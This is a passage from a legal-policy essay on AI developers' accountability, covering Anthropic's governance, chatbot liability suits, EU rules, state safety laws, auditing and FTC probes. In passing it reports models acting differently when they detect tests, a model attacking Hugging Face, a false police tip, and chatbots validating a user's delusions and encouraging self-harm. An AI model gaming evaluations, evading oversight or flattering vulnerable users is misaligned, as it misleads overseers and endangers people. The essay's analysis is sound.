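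The patient could afford one share, and even that would give her some rights. Under section 220, a stockholder with a proper purpose can ask to see board minutes and the papers the board received. She would have to give some credible evidence of wrongdoing, and her purpose would have to relate to her interest as a stockholder, so wanting to know why her operation was late would not be enough. The company could also insist that she keep what she read confidential.

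Listing also makes more information public. A Delaware PBC can keep its benefit report private, but a listed company has to publish its accounts, its main risks and many of its contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the prospectus's exhibits that Amazon has capped its stake at 12% and that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Investors can also sue under federal securities law, without meeting the 2% or $2 million test, if they lose money because a company misled them in its prospectus. Anthropic's statements about safety could therefore be grounds for a lawsuit, but only by people who bought its shares, and only for what they lost on them.

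### For and against guardians and founder control

Anthropic's first argument for its structure is that it limits pressure from investors. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders say the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". An ordinary board might have found that harder to defend to its stockholders. The prospectus describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and, according to UA.News, warns that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult. On the day of the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

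OpenAI can make a similar argument for its foundation, which is backed by two officials with their own legal powers. At both companies, the guardians can act before a model is released, without anyone having to prove an injury. If a model could do irreversible harm, this ability matters more than any right to sue afterwards.

There is little evidence that Anthropic's guardians would use their power. Holding back the model shows that the company's leaders will sometimes make a sacrifice, but they chose to do so themselves, so it doesn't show much about what the trust would do if they refused. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its appointments are consistent with that. Besides Narasimhan, the trust-elected directors in October were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. All three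 may be excellent directors, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

In *Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) says he thinks the company's governance can protect its promise to the public but cannot fulfil it without monitoring, because companies that discover a failure are often tempted to hide it. He credits Anthropic with writing rules before the law required them and explaining how it applied them. He also points to its own warnings that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover every use of those models, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

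If Gadinis is right, neither the guardians nor the courts can rely on the information the board receives. The directors who approved the hacking model might have read an evaluation in which it behaved well because it had detected that it was being tested. They would count as informed under the safe harbour, and the trustees would see no reason to remove them. Outside evaluators might catch the mistake, but a right to sue over how directors balance interests would not help much.

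In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Roberto Tallarita about what the programme's summary calls Anthropic's "experiment in corporate governance". Tallarita's earlier work with Bebchuk offers a useful test for such experiments: whether the people in charge have a personal reason to protect anyone besides stockholders. The trustees pass it in a limited sense, since they have no financial reason to favour stockholders. The founders have a stronger reason to care about the share price. Each has about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost each of them $2 billion on paper. They may accept such losses, and giving them control makes sense only if they do. Founders who cannot be outvoted can ignore investors who want more caution as well as those who want more profit.

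In Head Topics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, thinks PBC status could in theory help balance safety against growth, but that founder control leaves "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism". Losing that avenue matters less than it might seem, because shareholder votes at other companies have seldom done much for people outside them. Shell's shareholders, for example, strongly backed its climate strategy. But campaigners could at least embarrass Shell's directors with a large minority vote, whereas Anthropic's founders need not worry about losing a vote.

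Another objection is that people can disagree about what the mission requires. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania quoted in the same article, says the current meaning of socially responsible AI is "really contestable". One trustee could sincerely believe that releasing the hacking model serves humanity, because hospitals can use it to find their own weaknesses first, while another sincerely believes the opposite. The patient might agree with either of them, but she can only tell them her view by letter, and she has no vote when their terms end.

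ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) expects new pressure for profits to test the company's commitment. The Standard reports that once most of the founders have left and their share has disappeared, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so ordinary stockholders could not replace all their directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. Anthropic has also provided for the Class T share passing to someone who does not share its mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, and stockholders would still be the ones entitled to sue them for ignoring those provisions.

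## Can people harmed by an AI system sue its developer?

The patient whose operation came six weeks late may be able to sue the company that released the hacking model over her own injury, but she cannot enforce its balancing duty. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, lets people sue in their own names over harm caused by someone's carelessness or defective product. To sue, she doesn't need shares in the developer, a contract with it or help from a public official. She is an outsider to the AI system because she did not develop it, run a business on it or use it.

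### How bystanders gained a claim

Manufacturers were once liable mainly to people who bought from them directly. American courts dropped that limit for carelessness early in the twentieth century. Under product liability, a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, and California's Supreme Court extended this protection to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). A part of a nearly new car appeared to come loose, and the car crossed the road and hit another, killing the other driver. The court let her family sue the manufacturer, reasoning that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect the product and choose a different one.

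Company law does not give a greater right to complain to people who are less able to protect themselves by contract. A company's neighbours are less able to do so than the *BCE* bondholders were, yet they have less right to complain.

A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence, arguing that the developer failed to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, or in product liability, arguing that the system was defective. Both claims can require a court to examine how the developer weighed the person's safety against its own costs.

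### Was a safer design worth its cost?

The best-known formula for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York harbour and sank, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

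A precaution seldom removes the whole risk, so it is useful to compare its cost with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose the hacking model has a 5% chance each year of helping a gang shut down a hospital, which would do $200 million of harm. The developer could add a filter that refuses dangerous requests, at a cost of $4 million a year, including lost business from security firms it wrongly turns away. It could also pay staff to investigate every refused request, for another $5 million.

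| Safeguards | Total yearly cost | Chance of an attack | Expected harm per year | Harm prevented by the added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $10 million | |
| Filter | $4 million | 2% | $4 million | $6 million |
| Filter and staff investigations | $9 million | 1% | $2 million | $2 million |

The filter costs $4 million and prevents $6 million of harm, so a developer that left it out was careless. The investigations cost $5 million and prevent only $2 million of harm, so the developer need not add them, even though a gang may get past the filter without them.

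The directors' hour of discussion would not protect the company from the patient's lawsuit, because the court would decide whether the precautions were reasonable, not whether the board was informed. A record of the discussion could even hurt the company. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld punitive damages (money awarded to punish the defendant, on top of compensation) over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The evidence suggested that managers had known of cheap fixes for the fuel tank and put them off to save money.

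Real cases seldom include a figure like 5%, and juries don't usually do the multiplication. If the filter had cut the risk only from 3% to 2%, it would have prevented $2 million of harm, and the developer could have left it out. The two sides would argue over such estimates with little past experience to base them on.

The formula also includes everybody's losses, but the patient recovers only her own. If the people who sue successfully recover a tenth of the $200 million, a developer without the filter can expect to pay $1 million a year, which is less than the filter costs. The developer recoups the cost of the filter only if victims recover at least 40% of their total losses, or if punitive damages make up the difference.

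In product liability, the comparison is called the risk-utility test. The question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost, taking into account the effect on the product's usefulness. California's version helps plaintiffs because, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. She can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

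A developer's own rules can help show that a safer design was possible. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT planned how she could give up her medication over 25 days, and that this led to her death. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and could have applied one to prescriptions. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. The comparison suggests that a limit was feasible, but a court would still have to consider the patients who benefit from asking about their medicines.

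### Suits by users' families

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida, alleging that the app was defective and its makers had been careless towards children. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech, and she allowed the product claims where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

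Her ruling has encouraged later plaintiffs, but other courts need not follow it. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT gave him advice on suicide and discouraged him from seeking help. In its first formal response, filed that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis support more than a hundred times, that he had risk factors before he began using it, and that he had misused the product. It also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That law is hard to apply to a chatbot, because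 the chatbot composes the text itself.

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. According to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a February 2026 court order combined twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion concerned deaths. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side in August. Families were still pursuing the litigation on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the father of a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had joined it. No reported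 ruling has decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

### The estate of Suzanne Adams

One case in the San Francisco proceeding concerns a woman killed by a ChatGPT user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at the home they shared in Connecticut and then killed himself. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the case under the name of her executor, First County Bank. According to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*, the chatbot had told Soelberg that he was not crazy and that his vigilance was justified. It also agreed that his friends were trying to kill him, and told him that his mother's printer was being used for surveillance.

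The bank sued in December 2025, and Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court less than three weeks later. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that both suits make the same types of claim, including negligence, strict liability, wrongful death and survival. A wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the dead person's relatives, while a survival claim continues the claim that the dead person would have had.

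OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case as a duplicate. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026), he reasoned that a design that encourages harm to third parties is not necessarily the same as one that encourages self-harm. He decided only whether both cases could run at once. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty of care.

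Her estate has some advantages over the Raines, because nobody can argue that she misused the product or accepted its terms of service. But another person killed her, so the estate must show that his conversations with the chatbot contributed to the killing and that OpenAI could have foreseen that kind of harm. The defence can point to other causes, including Soelberg's history of alcohol abuse and his mental decline after a divorce.

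### Tumbler Ridge

The suits over a school shooting in Canada go further, because they blame OpenAI partly for not telling the police about the shooter. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother, then six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account without telling the police. She then opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

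By November 2026, 41 suits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting were before a federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs include victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). They say that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the shooter's account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for a report.

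Thirty complaints filed in September accuse OpenAI's leaders of overruling its safety team to protect the company's image. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes their claim that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation". Unlike the residents of the lorry street, these plaintiffs can raise that complaint as part of a legal claim, and if they can prove that the company failed to consider the victims, that is evidence of carelessness. They can also ask for evidence, and Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reports that they want all the internal documents on the decision, as well as damages and measures to prevent another attack. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said it was false that Chris Lehane, the executive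 the suits blame, was involved.

The main legal obstacle is that American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The plaintiffs rely on an exception from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court let her parents sue, because a therapist who recognises a serious danger from a patient must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at Tumbler Ridge, argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some of its users, including the attacker.

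OpenAI replied in a filing on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company added that from November 2025 the account's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Those claims bear on whether OpenAI could have identified the victims, which matters because California's legislature limited therapists' duty to threats against people they can reasonably identify.

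A duty to report would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Many users write violent fiction or say things in anger, and if the company reported all of them to the police, some would be searched or arrested. Others might stop confiding in a chatbot. Critics of *Tarasoff* made a similar objection about therapy, and the court thought protecting victims mattered more. That reasoning is harder to apply to a company with hundreds of millions of users, because even a small rate of false alarms would send the police a great many reports. But the plaintiffs can argue for a much narrower duty, which would apply when a company's own trained reviewers have recommended a report.

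OpenAI also argues that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. If it is not a product, the plaintiffs lose their claims over its design and must rely on negligence.

The two sides also disagree about where the case should be heard. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun laws and schools. The province answered that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's review records, is in the United States, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026). Some families also fear that the province's wrongful-death rules would leave them little more than their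 funeral costs. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear the dispute over where the case belongs on 17 December 2026.

OpenAI is using similar defences in Florida, where victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, summarises one as the claim that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaints, and Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that the company asked the court in November to dismiss them again. A newer suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that the chatbot gave a North Carolina woman a personalised plan for killing her husband. OpenAI may find foreseeability harder to dispute in that case because, if the allegation is true, the conversation had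 one obvious victim.

### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, classifies software, including AI systems, as a product, so European claimants will not have to argue that point. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products, but a substantially modified product can count as new, which may matter for chatbots that their developers keep changing. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

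Any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product may claim, whether or not she bought or used it. She need not show that the maker was careless. She can recover for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to her psychological health;
- damage to property, unless she uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that she does not use professionally.

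If the directive applied to the Tumbler Ridge claims, the bereaved families and a pupil with a diagnosed trauma could be covered, but the province and the school district could not claim as injured parties because they are not natural persons. A hospital could not recover for records locked in an attack either. Its patient could claim if the attack made her health worse, and the gang's part in it would not in itself reduce what the developer owed her. If the developer were outside the EU, she could normally also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

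Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive contains no formula for weighing the cost of a safer design, although some courts, including Germany's, have asked whether a safer design was available and reasonable. Developers still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has excluded that defence.

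The rules on proof may help claimants most. A claimant who presents enough to make her case plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

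The directive doesn't fully resolve chatbot cases, because its recitals distinguish software from information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the paper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A developer might compare its chatbot's advice to the newspaper's tip. Claimants would answer that the fault lies in how the software flatters or encourages a disturbed user, not in one wrong fact.

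In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue under national fault rules for more than physical harm, including discrimination. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Someone whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job must rely on national law and discrimination rules, or on the AI-specific statutes that regulators enforce.

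### Harms that injury law leaves out

Even a person with a serious injury can lose because she cannot prove causation. The hospital patient would have to find out which model the gang used, which criminals do not usually disclose. She would then have to show that the model's help made a difference. If three competitors' models would have written the same code, the developer will argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The developer holds the logs that could settle this, and in the Tumbler Ridge litigation OpenAI has asked the judge to keep the attacker's full chat history sealed.

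Small harms spread over many people are hard to sue over. Suppose an AI route planner, rather than a manager, had sent the lorries down the residential street. The two hundred people it wakes might each value their lost sleep at £600 a year. Their total loss of £120,000 is slightly more than the £110,000 the company saves, so the route does more harm than good. But few people would pay a lawyer to recover £600, and product liability does not cover ordinary tiredness. American class actions, which combine many small claims, seldom work for personal injuries because each person's exposure and health differ. The residents might have a nuisance claim against the haulier, but probably not against the company that wrote the software.

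People who lose only money usually have no claim either. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled on a gas leak near Los Angeles, after which thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. It held that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence, because it saw no workable way to limit who could claim. The same rule would apply to a pharmacy that loses trade while the hospital is shut. It might also apply to a supplier that goes bankrupt because a customer's AI system wrongly marked it as a bad risk, though another branch of law, such as defamation, might help the supplier.

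Injury law also doesn't award damages to a person whose safety a developer undervalued but who came to no harm. If the company leaves out the $4 million filter and no gang attacks, the patients faced a risk that was unreasonable under the formula, but none of them can sue for damages. A court will sometimes act to prevent harm, but only for someone in particular danger. In April 2026 a woman who feared her former boyfriend sued OpenAI, claiming that he would return to ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked for the time being and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. She could identify the man, the account and the threat, but a patient worried about a future attack on some hospital could not.

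## What can regulators, auditors and whistleblowers enforce against AI developers?

A patient who fears an attack on her hospital cannot claim damages until she is hurt, but a regulator can act sooner. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to plan for disasters and publish their plans. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. Outsiders can complain under several of these laws, but none expressly lets them sue a developer for breaking its safety duties.

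### Three state laws for the largest developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

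SB 53 does not cover the hospital patient because of how it defines catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The gang was using the hacking model as a tool, and the gang's attack did only $200 million of harm.

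Several real incidents probably fall outside it too. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions an Anthropic model that sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. If nobody was killed or injured and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the developer would have to report such an incident only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

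Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The Office must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the Office will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed the requirement that developers publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. The amendments also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

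New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the changes in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that large developers must fund and that can write further reporting rules.

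The first version of New York's law allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, and let the attorney general ask for a court order (Counsel Stack, *N.Y. General Business § 1422*, 2026). The governor pressed for much lower amounts, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million, and the section on violations no longer mentions court orders.

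Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It has the same penalties as New York's law and requires developers to publish frameworks from 2028.

Suppose the developer of the hacking model promises in its framework to run the filter that refuses dangerous requests, then leaves the filter out to save $4 million a year. Once all three laws apply, the three attorneys general could together recover at most $3 million for a first violation, so leaving the filter out would be cheaper. If they sued again the next year, the maximum would be $7 million. The patient would receive none of this money. The laws do not specify how to count violations, so an attorney general might argue that each model, or each day, is a separate one.

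Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits over violations, while California lets only its attorney general seek penalties but doesn't expressly bar private suits. A lawyer might therefore try California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another law. Plaintiffs can win court orders and refunds under it but not damages, and no reported case has tested this approach.

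Federal law could override all three statutes. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes President Trump's executive order of December 2025 as an attempt to take control of AI regulation away from the states. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute, but Congress can, and the federal government can ask a court to strike one down. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. All three statutes also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead, if the state has approved that rule.

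### Auditors whom the developer chooses

These laws rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, and an independent auditor could check those reports. New York's bill originally required audits, but the requirement was dropped, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in the country to require audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and met its publication duties.

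The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and forbid it to take notes.

The auditor must report any significant departure from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may first remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the kind of material it removed and explains why. The attorney general also receives the redacted copy. The Act doesn't give the auditor a right to publish the report, even if the auditor thinks the developer has removed too much.

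The rule on payment does not stop the developer from hiring a different auditor next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. People have long had the same concern about financial auditors. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. The Illinois ban on financial interests may or may not cover a consulting contract like that one.

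California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither makes a developer hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and procedures for approving "independent verification organizations", but sets no deadline for approving any. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The person suing could therefore use a bad audit against the developer, and a good audit would not defeat the claim on its own. The original bill would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

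The other California law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may check whether an AI system meets state law. Anyone may report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can strike the auditor off or refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it, but the final version only stops them seeking or accepting one during the audit. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier version, the register was meant to be ready in case a future law required audits. The auditor must give its report to the company, but the summary mentions no duty to publish it.

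Evaluators can also work inside the developer and watch decisions as they happen. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators from outside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might notice a safety problem before a model's release, whereas an annual auditor could arrive months afterwards. But no law requires developers to accept embedded evaluators, so the developer decides whom to admit, what they may see and publish, and when they have to leave. Ben & Jerry's independent directors were in a similar position, since they knew a great deal about the company but depended on an owner that could change the rules.

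### Employees who report a danger

Developers' employees are often the first to know about a problem. Gadinis, who considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's governance, cites corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew about the problems long before outsiders did.

Suppose an engineer on the hacking model's safety team learns that the developer dropped the filter its framework promised, though its website still advertises it. SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. She can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody with authority inside the company. A large developer must also let its safety staff report problems anonymously, and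 must send monthly updates to those who do. It must pass these reports to its directors every quarter, except to any director accused in one.

If the company dismisses her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) summarises the relief as injunctions and legal fees. The Act does not affect her remedies under other laws, so she may be able to claim lost pay under California's general whistleblower statute.

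SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who saw the same documents would have to rely on the general statute. The Legislature removed contractors from the bill, although developers often pay outsiders to test their models. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) praises the secure channel for reports and the duty to post notices of employees' rights at work, but concludes that the law falls short overall.

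The engineer's lawsuit would be about her job, and she cannot ask the court to make the company add the filter. The Act does not protect her if she tells a journalist or the patient. The attorney general can act on her report, but the report is exempt from the public records law, so the patient might never learn of it.

Illinois has similar protections, but employees there bring retaliation suits under the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York removed the whistleblower section from its bill, so employees there must rely on the state's ordinary labour law.

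### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

All three state laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also prohibit large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, but the developer that boasted about a filter it had dropped would struggle to claim that exemption.

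The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act on a much wider range of statements. It can pursue any claim likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her choices. In 2014, the messaging company Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had falsely promised that users' messages would disappear. A company can often comply with such an order by dropping the promise instead of keeping it. The developer could delete the sentence about the filter and keep selling the model without a filter.

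The FTC can also act against an unfair practice even if the company has been honest about it. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. This test resembles the formula for negligence in *Carroll Towing*. The filter would have prevented more harm than it cost, and a hospital patient could do nothing to protect herself, so the FTC could argue that leaving the filter out was unfair.

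The law refers to injury to consumers, but that can include people who, like the patient, never used the company's product. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld a case against a website that sold the private telephone records of people who were not its customers. The FTC can also act when a criminal directly caused the harm. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court let it pursue a hotel group whose poor security had allegedly let hackers steal the payment details of more than 600,000 guests.

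Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a source said the agency would probably look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget. When the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith. Its earlier inquiry into OpenAI began in 2023 with a 20-page letter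 of questions.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products do. But he also sits on the White House's AI task force, which according to Engadget is more interested in promoting the industry than regulating it, and the president has promised to "only encourage AI". An FTC chairman risks far more by disappointing the president, who could fire him, than by disappointing the patient. State attorneys general answer to different voters, and eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before the subpoenas became public.

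The day before the FTC's investigation became public, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to put safety systems in place against major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, describes the accord as self-regulatory. No statute requires companies to follow it, so no court or agency can penalize a company just for ignoring it. The FTC might treat a broken pledge as deceptive if the company had also advertised it to customers, but otherwise the public can only complain.

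### The EU AI Act

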